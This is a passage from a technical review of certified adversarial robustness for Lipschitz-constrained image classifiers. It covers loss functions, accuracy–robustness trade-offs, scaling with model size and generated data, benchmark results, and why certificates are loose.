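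Lai and colleagues justify the loss with a theorem that the average margin loss on the training data can't fall far below the test error if the network's complexity is low. However, their bound on the complexity is too loose for the theorem to be informative for images. The bound equals L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A CIFAR-10 image whose values are all 0.5 has length 27.7, so for L = τ = 1 the theorem guarantees only that the loss exceeds a negative number. The paper's measurements are better evidence. No training example reached a margin above 2, even with a larger γ in the certificate regularization.

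They also compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100. The median was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization had the highest variance, 0.100, compared with 0.073 for cross-entropy and 0.080 for annealing. This is consistent with its reward for larger margins, which doesn't shrink as the margin grows. The cross-entropy median shows that a 1-Lipschitz network doesn't need an explicit margin term to get certificates well above zero.

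Adding logit annealing changed BRONet's accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points. M and L denote a medium and a large version.

| Network and dataset | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
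| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss led to more correct predictions and more small radii, but fewer large radii. On the datasets with more classes, it didn't lower any of the four figures.

### The same boundaries with different certificates

Béthune and colleagues argue that many 1-Lipschitz classifiers are inaccurate because of the loss, not the Lipschitz constraint. They start from the premise that the constraint rules out no decision boundary, because shrinking a network's scores can make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also prove that any two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets makes the same predictions as the signed distance to its boundary, which is 1-Lipschitz. If a gap separates the classes, some 1-Lipschitz MaxMin network therefore makes no errors.

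Their second premise is that the loss determines which of these functions the network learns. At a very low temperature, the loss depends almost only on whether predictions are correct. At a very high temperature, minimizing it maximizes the average of y · f(x), where f is the single score of a two-class network and the label y is 1 or −1. In this average, the certified radius is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Maximizing the average is the same problem as estimating the Wasserstein distance between the two classes.

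The function with the largest average margin can be a very poor classifier, even if the classes don't overlap. Béthune and colleagues give an example on a line, with 100 examples of class A at 0, 4, 8, …, 396 and 100 examples of class B at 3, 7, 11, …, 399. The best function falls by 3 from each A to the B that follows it and can rise by at most 1 before the next A, so it falls by at least 2 from each pair to the next. In all but at most two pairs, it therefore has the same sign on both examples and gets one of them wrong. At least 98 of the 200 predictions are wrong, although the signed distance function classifies every example correctly with a radius of at least 0.5.

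The hinge loss moves between these extremes through its target margin. A combined loss, called HKR, adds the two objectives:

−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

With α = 0, the HKR loss depends only on the average margin, and with a large α, the hinge term dominates. Béthune and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses with different settings. The networks fell along a common front, on which higher clean accuracy came with lower robust accuracy. With a suitable setting, a small network reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout.

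The claim about boundaries holds, but part of the proof doesn't apply to the networks they trained. They define their networks by the mixed norms in Anil and colleagues' universality theorem but use orthogonal matrices, which can exceed those limits. The rescaling argument fills this gap because a norm-constrained MaxMin network can reproduce a rescaled ReLU network, but the argument guarantees only tiny certificates. No one has yet proven that spectral-norm MaxMin networks can always come close to the signed distance function.

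A proof that a network exists also doesn't show that training will find it, but experiments by Béthune and colleagues show that training can find complicated boundaries. They fitted one Lipschitz-constrained network to the signed distance from a Koch snowflake, a very jagged curve, and trained another to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. The second network had memorized noise, so a Lipschitz constraint alone doesn't prevent overfitting.

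They prove that, with L and the temperature fixed, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the number of training examples grows. They also bound the number of examples needed when a classifier may abstain below a margin m. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so they conclude that a network of any size carries no risk of overfitting if m is suitable. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of input values, which makes it too large to be useful for images. For 3,072 input values between 0 and 1 and m = 1, it exceeds 10^2,000 examples.

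Their experiments are more informative. They trained networks on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set at several temperatures. At low temperatures, the networks needed more data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. At high temperatures, the gap was small, but accuracy stopped improving. The best temperature therefore depends on how much data is available and on the desired balance between accuracy and robustness.

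### Adjusting the constant during training

LiST (Lipschitz scaling training), which Chiron and colleagues published in July 2026, sets this balance automatically. It keeps the temperature at 1 and changes L until the network is calibrated, instead of fixing L at 1 and tuning the temperature. In a calibrated network, for example, 80% of the predictions with a probability of 0.8 are correct.

The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. After training, one divides the scores by the number T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. Like any rescaling of the scores, this leaves the certified radii unchanged. LiST uses T during training instead. It holds out 10% of the training data, and after each epoch it computes T on these examples and sets

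L ← L/T.

LiST tightens the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, L, if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. Each of the 18 layers has a norm of L^(1/18). The next epoch trains the weights under the new limit, which changes the boundary and the radii. Once L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, LiST freezes it and trains for another 100 epochs on all the data.

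On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 after about 2,200 epochs. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. Temperature scaling of a trained 1-Lipschitz network doesn't work as a shortcut. It gives a constant of only 1.85, because that network is much less accurate and should be less confident.

Chiron and colleagues compared LiST with networks with the same design but fixed constants. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The attack column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

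| Training | Clean | Calibration error | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 3.21% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 0.79% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.93% | 1.17% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

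From L = 4 upwards, a larger constant raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, as expected from Béthune and colleagues' argument. Certified accuracy overstates the loss of robustness, though. At L = 128, the network still classified 32.76% of the images correctly under the attacks at a radius of 0.5, while its certified accuracy was almost zero even at the much smaller radius of 36/255.

The certified accuracy of LiST without an offset is uncertain. The table gives 34.52%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, but another table in the same paper gives 25.78% for the same setting. In either case, calibration doesn't produce the constant with the highest certified accuracy. LiST reached 63.06% with an offset of 3, which has to be chosen by hand.

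The improvement in calibration is also smaller than it looks, because Chiron and colleagues didn't apply temperature scaling to the networks with fixed constants. Temperature scaling could make the L = 4 network far better calibrated without changing its accuracy or its certificates. LiST adds a way to find a constant without trying many values, and a final stage that returns the held-out examples to training. That stage raised clean accuracy by at most 0.52 points and certified accuracy by at most 0.58 points, with both of these largest gains coming from a single run on Tiny-ImageNet.

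Chiron and colleagues' proof that a calibrating constant exists assumes that the trained network changes continuously with L, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee, and it doesn't show that the constant is unique. The value also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 5.2. They attribute this to a simpler task, but overfitting is at least as plausible. A network trained on few examples makes more mistakes on held-out images, so LiST lowers its confidence by tightening the constraint.

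## How much accuracy the guarantee costs

In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, tightening the Lipschitz constant from 128 to 1 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.55% to 63.14%. This loss may be unavoidable because no classifier can be both accurate and robust on such images. Such a classifier may instead exist, but training would need more images or a larger network to find it. Weak layers and training methods could also explain part of the loss, which better design would remove.

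### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In its construction, each example has a label y (1 or −1), one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

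With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and 1,000 weak features, the sign of one weak feature gives the right label only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can move this average from about 0.1y to about −0.1y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands this attack, but its accuracy is 90%.

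More complicated classifiers can't avoid the conflict. In 10% of the examples the strong feature is wrong, and a classifier with more than 90% accuracy has to follow the weak features on some of these. The attack makes the other 90% look just like this 10%, with strong and weak features that disagree, but in these examples the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a tenth of the inputs where the features disagree, so under attack it is right on at most a tenth of the 90%, or 9% of all examples. It would gain even less accuracy under attack if it made its 1% of errors on other inputs.

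*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a robust classifier can use only features that still predict the label after the perturbation, which may exclude the ones that make an ordinary classifier accurate.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this objection, because after the attack a typical input is over 50 million times more likely to come from the other class than from its own. The attack has therefore changed the best answer, which a barely visible change to a photograph of a cat doesn't do.

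The conflict also depends on the norm. Shifting 1,000 features by 0.2 each is a small change in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 length is 6.3, more than the 2 needed to reverse the strong feature. Under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255, the classifier that averages the weak features is still about 99.9% accurate, so this example has no conflict at the radii that most Lipschitz networks certify.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between classes in several benchmark datasets of real images. It found the classes far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic. The ℓ2 distances that Huster and colleagues measured are consistent with this. They allow a radius of 2.29 for 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, about 16 times 36/255.

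Such measurements cover only the images in the dataset. With unlimited data, images from different classes might be much closer together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges this, but argues that close pairs must be rare, since they don't appear in the test sets. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, add that people recognize most images accurately and are not misled by small perturbations, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.

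Ambiguous images put some limit on accuracy, because no classifier can always be right about a blurred picture that could be either a cat or a dog. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper bound on certified accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations from this ambiguity. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of points in the plane, certified accuracy levelled off below the bound, so ambiguity explained only part of the loss.

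### Network size

A robust classifier may exist and still need more parameters than present networks have. Bubeck and Sellke studied this possibility in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d input values each. The law makes three main assumptions:

- Any L-Lipschitz function of a random input rarely deviates from its average by much more than L/√d. This property, a form of isoperimetry, holds for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
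- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow if it had learned only the true pattern.
- The parameters have limited size, and changing them slightly changes the output only slightly.

Under these assumptions, the model's Lipschitz constant L is at least √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors. Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit the labels when L is unrestricted.

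The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the probability that a single function matches the noise in the labels. An L-Lipschitz function fixed before the data is drawn matches the noise in n labels with probability of only about exp(−nd/L²), because its values hardly vary between inputs. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) clearly different functions, so for one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L².

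The law does not rule out small networks that certify a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. For this dataset, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The law measures slopes for inputs of length about 1 and labels of 1 and −1, so CIFAR-10 images and the network's scores must be rescaled to match. Pixel values typically lie about 0.25 from their average, which gives a centred image a length of about 14. To certify a radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz network with a single score needs scores of only ±0.141. After rescaling, its slope is about 98, and the required number of parameters is roughly 154 million / 98², or 16,000. This is a rough estimate that ignores the constants. CIFAR-10 labels also contain little noise, and the law gives no bound without noise.

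To test the capacity of 1-Lipschitz networks, Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network of CPL layers and a fully connected network of AOL layers for 3,000 epochs, with a large target margin and no random cropping or flipping of the images. The fully connected network certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, about seven times the customary 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Capacity was therefore not the limit with 50,000 training images, but Prach and Lampert expect that much larger datasets would need larger networks.

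*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite problem, that the best Lipschitz networks of the time tended to underfit more than overfit. This is compatible with Prach and Lampert's finding, because their networks needed a very large number of epochs to overfit. A network can have enough capacity and still fit the data badly after a training run of normal length.

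### Training data

Robust classification can need far more training examples than ordinary classification. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks on training sets of different sizes. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer images than accuracy under attack. According to Prach and Lampert, the same work gives a theoretical example where one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows almost as fast as √d, where d is the input dimension.

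Prach and Lampert proved that the gap can be exponential. In their example, the first d − 1 features are 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is δ times the label, where δ is tiny.

- An accurate classifier is easy to learn, because the sign of the last feature is always the label.
- A perfectly robust classifier exists. It ignores the last feature, rounds the others to 1 or −1 and applies φ.
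- A robust classifier is almost impossible to learn. A perturbation of size δ can set the last feature to zero, so the classifier has to know φ, and the label of one combination reveals nothing about the others.

The proof uses ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features for n training examples. With 50,000 examples, this gives 23 features and about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training data cover at most 1.2%. Any learning method can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average over all the rules.

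Image labels are not arbitrary in this way, so the theorem only shows that such a gap is possible. To measure how much data matters in practice, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less. Convolutional and fully connected networks did about equally well after long training.

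They suggest a reason for this pattern. If the prediction for a test image depends only on the few training images most similar to it, the chance that the n-th training image becomes one of them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of n adds the same amount.

Their certified network reached 62% accuracy with all 50,000 images, while an ordinary network reached 94%. At 5 points per doubling of the training set, closing this gap would take 6.4 doublings, or about 4.2 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the curve flattens as accuracy approaches 100%, as they saw on MNIST.

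CIFAR-10 resembles the theoretical example in another way. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on images rebuilt from only some of the components. The table shows test accuracies, with certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network, certified |
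|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Principal components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone. A certified network can't use them, because a small perturbation can overwrite them.

These faint components don't explain most of the gap, however. With only the first 512 components, the ordinary network still reached 91% and the certified network 61%, so removing the faint ones narrowed the gap from 32 points to 30. The first 512 components may also contain useful but fragile patterns, which the experiment doesn't separate out.

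### Generated images

Because more photographs of the right kind are hard to find, researchers have turned to artificial images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on the original training set alone and added the generated images to adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. This raised accuracy under attack considerably, and even unrealistic random images helped.

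Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, trained certified networks on a mix of real and generated images. The generated images came from a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In every epoch, 30% of the images were real and 70% generated. For a large network with LOT layers, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rose from 64.39% to 69.05%, and clean accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.42%. One would expect both to rise if a shortage of data had been limiting them.

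For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.50% to 41.78% when it was trained without its random shortcut. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%. The networks whose gap between training and test accuracy shrank most also tended to gain the most certified accuracy. However, a certified method that bounds each layer's possible outputs became much worse with generated images.

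The gains soon levelled off. An earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), reports certified accuracies for the large LOT network of 68.93% with one million generated images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Each 600-epoch run used about 21 million generated images, counting repeats, so it went through a set of one million about 21 times and a set of ten million only about twice. Repeating the smaller set worked just as well. Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated images, but these results don't support that, and the ℓ∞-distance network did best with the smallest set.

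Generated images also help much less than real ones. Adding a million of them to 50,000 real images makes the training set 21 times as large, which is more than four doublings, but the LOT network gained about 4.5 points. Prach and Lampert measured roughly the same gain from one doubling of real data. The comparison is loose because the networks differ.

The reason the generated images help is not obvious, since the diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* suggests that generated images are easier to classify on average, so adding them lowers the share of hard examples and training can concentrate on a robust boundary for the rest. Networks fit the generated images faster, which supports this explanation. Training on generated images alone made the results worse.

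Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack, without a certificate. The scaling law fitted in that work predicts a ceiling of about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach, a billion times as many. These figures are for ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't apply directly to ℓ2 certificates.

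### The benchmark record

The table below gives the main ℓ2 results, as listed by Hu and colleagues. The 2021 and 2022 rows are included to show how much results have improved since then. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% | – |
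| CIFAR-10: AOL, 2022 | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10: BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10: BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
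| ImageNet: BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| ImageNet: BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet: LiResNet, trained for radius 1 | 51 million | no | 18.8% | – | – | 14.2% |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

Ordinary networks trained only on CIFAR-10 reach about 94% or 95% clean accuracy. The best LipNeXt model comes within about two points of this, but its certified accuracy is 11 points lower at a radius of 36/255 and 37 points lower at 108/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap in clean accuracy is much larger. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, reaches about 76%, and networks trained on much larger image collections have passed 90%. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% with two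 billion parameters.

The loss of accuracy depends on the radius the guarantee covers. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for radii of 36/255 and 1, and the model for radius 1 has a clean accuracy 16 points lower.

The ranking of the networks also depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but at 108/255 it beats the larger LipNeXt model by 5.7 points. SLL, at 47.1%, also beats both LipNeXt models at that radius. A user who needs protection against larger perturbations would therefore choose a different network from one who looks only at 36/255, the radius that papers usually report first.

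Prach and Lampert showed how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the training objective alone by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with different settings of a single loss function. The loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a number t, then computes a cross-entropy with offset. With t = 0, scaling up the scores doesn't change the loss, so training does not favor large scores. The network then reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy. With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% and 61.7%. The 1-Lipschitz layers therefore reduce clean accuracy very little, and the drop appears when training also favors a useful certified radius.

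The type of Lipschitz layer makes little difference to certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which Lai and colleagues trained networks of 59 to 83 million parameters with seven types of layer, using generated images as extra data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 52.2% to 54.5% at 108/255. At 36/255, the Cayley layer reached 77.7%, which is 16.3 points higher than in 2021. Since the layer is the same, the gain comes from larger networks, better training and extra data. Much of the loss of accuracy that seemed to come from certification in 2021 was therefore due to the methods of the time.

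#### How much of LipNeXt's lead comes from size

LipNeXt's highest scores come from models much larger than their rivals. At a similar size on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is almost the same as BRONet's, and its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 32.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 29.0% for a 75-million-parameter BRONet. The design therefore has some advantage at similar sizes, but its main benefit is that it makes very large models practical.

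On ImageNet at radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by 3%. Their table also includes a BRONet trained with generated images, which reaches 40.7% certified accuracy. LipNeXt beats that network by 0.5 points, with 23 times as many parameters but no generated images. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads by 8.2 points, but the only other network listed has 51 million parameters, about a fortieth as many.

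The 81.7% on CIFAR-10 also depends on outside data. LipNeXt used the generated images from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. According to Prach and Lampert, that paper filtered its images with a model trained on 940 million other images. The filtering may have added information that the CIFAR-10 training set doesn't contain, so the result is not comparable with those of networks trained on that set alone.

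All the LipNeXt figures come from its developers. The survey by Brau and colleagues covers LipNeXt but deliberately doesn't rank methods by performance, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

### What larger models gain

Hu and colleagues studied the effect of network size on 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes, at radius 1. They first varied the width (the number of channels) with the depth fixed at 32 blocks, then varied the depth with the width fixed at 2,048.

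| Width, at depth 32 | Clean | Certified | Depth, at width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 channels added 3.3 points of certified accuracy, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 added 3.8, so the gains from width had not started to shrink at 4,096 channels. Extra depth seems to stop helping after about 64 blocks.

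The last depth figure is doubtful, however. In a third series, Hu and colleagues kept the number of parameters at one billion and varied the shape of the network. One model has the same depth of 128 and width of 2,048, but they report 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy for it instead of 47.5% and 26.8%, and don't explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, certified accuracy was still rising at 128 blocks. In the third series, certified accuracy was highest, at 30.0%, with a depth of 32, but the five models differ by only 1.4 points, less than the unexplained 2.1-point difference between the two results for the same depth and width.

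On the small CIFAR-10 dataset, a larger model can lose certified accuracy. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, when Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt or added generated images.

| Change on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 64 to 256 million parameters, original images only | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Generated images added, at 256 million parameters | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
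| From 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Without extra images, the larger model was more accurate and certified more images at the smallest radius, but fewer at the larger ones. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy fell as they enlarged the model further. They attribute this to robust overfitting, where a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. The first row could also reflect a different division of the available margin, with the larger network gaining many small radii at the expense of a few large ones.

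The results in the second row support overfitting as the explanation. Generated images helped more at larger radii, and when they were used, enlarging the network no longer reduced certified accuracy at any radius. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, going from 64 to 256 million parameters improved all the figures even without generated images.

On the full ImageNet dataset of more than a million training images, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. If each further doubling added another 0.9 points at radius 36/255, reaching 50% would take almost ten doublings, or about two trillion parameters. Increasing size alone is therefore an inefficient way to close the gap on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained these models without generated images and left training on large collections of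 captioned images to future work.

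## How tight the certificates are, and how they compare with other methods

The share of images on which a network is truly robust lies between two figures that one can measure. For a given norm and radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Chiron and colleagues use the two outer figures to bracket the middle one, because computing it exactly is NP-hard.

### The measured gap

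Published figures bound the robust accuracy of a 2022 network of CPL layers from both sides. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 78.5%. Hu and colleagues list its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 as 64.4%, and *LipShiFT* (2025) gives its accuracy under AutoAttack at 36/255 as 71.3%. The attack was almost certainly bounded in ℓ2 too, because no known CIFAR-10 network is nearly that accurate when every coordinate can change by 36/255. If so, the true robust accuracy lies between 64.4% and 71.3%. Successful attacks account for 7.2 of the 14.1 points between clean and certified accuracy. The other 6.9 points come from images that have no certificate but that the attacks failed to break.

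For newer classifiers, the published figures for certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are harder to compare. Lai and colleagues certify BRONet in ℓ2 but attack it in ℓ∞. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, higher than its 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack when both cover the same perturbations, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how tight the certificates are.

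Chiron and colleagues certified their 2026 networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.141) but attacked them at 0.5. The results still give a minimum for the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at 36/255. Every perturbation allowed at 0.141 is also allowed at 0.5, so accuracy under attack can't be lower at the smaller radius. For the network with a Lipschitz constant of 32, accuracy under attack is at least 41.93% at 36/255 and certified accuracy is 30.83%, a gap of at least 11 points. With a constant of 128, the gap is at least 32 points.

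The training loss can explain the second figure. With L = 128, a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of √2 · 128 · 0.141, or about 25.6. The gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero at a margin of 10, so training stops enlarging the margins long before they are large enough for a certificate.

Other certified networks have much smaller gaps. SortNet's was 1.1 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the best interval-trained networks in Lai and colleagues' comparison have a gap of about 3 points at 2/255. The gap can also depend on the radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) studies Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel, and reports that their gap seems to grow with the radius. It gives three reasons:

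- the bounds are tight only at small radii, and larger ones would need more robust but less accurate networks,
- the certificates allow for output changes that become less feasible as the radius grows,
- the attacks may miss the worst perturbation.

### Three sources of looseness

Let r be the true distance from an input to the decision boundary and M the margin. K is the product of the layer norms, L the network's actual Lipschitz constant, and L_x its constant within distance r of the input. The certified radius is M/(√2 · K), so

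r / certified radius = (K / L) · (L / L_x) · (√2 · L_x · r / M).

Each of the three factors is at least 1. K/L measures how much the product of the layer norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, and L/L_x measures how much using one constant for all inputs loosens the certificate. The last factor is the steepest rate at which the margin can fall near the input, divided by M/r, its average rate of fall on the way to the boundary.

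For example, suppose M = 0.5, r = 0.8, K = 1, L = 0.9 and L_x = 0.7. The factors are 1.11, 1.29 and 1.58, and their product is 2.26. The certified radius is therefore 0.354, while the true distance is 0.8.

For the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured in 2018, the corresponding factors were about 40, 1.13 and 1.82. Orthogonal weights and sorting activations are designed to reduce the first factor. If every layer preserves the gradient's length, including the last, the difference between any two scores has slope √2 at almost every input. K, L and L_x are then all 1, and only the last factor can still exceed 1, because the direction of steepest descent may change between the input and the boundary.

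### Signed distance classifiers

The last factor also disappears if the score equals the distance to the boundary. Suppose there are two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score F, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The certified radius is |F(x)|, which can't exceed the distance r from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifier" for a classifier whose design makes the two equal. They cite the result that F is the signed distance near the boundary if F is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary.

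The reason is that the gradient of such a function doesn't change along its own direction. Differentiating ‖∇F‖² = 1 gives

H · ∇F = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A straight path against the gradient therefore lowers the size of the score at a rate of exactly 1, and reaches the boundary after a distance of |F(x)|. The boundary can't be farther away than that, and the certificate proves that it isn't nearer. The path also ends at the closest point of the boundary, x − F(x) · ∇F(x), so a single gradient gives the smallest adversarial perturbation.

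This argument requires smoothness. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 wherever the gradient exists. At the input (1, 1) its value is 1, but the nearest point of the boundary is (0, 0), which is √2 away. The straight path there runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the value falls at a rate of only 0.707, so the certificate covers 71% of the distance.

### The problem with corners

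MaxMin, ReLU and the absolute value all produce functions made of flat pieces. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that this rules out exact certificates in general, even if the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. The argument runs as follows:

- A piecewise-linear network has a decision boundary made of flat pieces, which can meet at corners.
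- The inputs at distance exactly ε from such a boundary generally form a curved surface, because around a corner they follow an arc of radius ε.
- A Lipschitz certificate covers the inputs whose margin exceeds a fixed threshold. The edge of the certified region is therefore a level curve of the margin, which again consists of flat pieces.
- A curved surface and a flat-sided one can't coincide, so the certificate misses some robust inputs.

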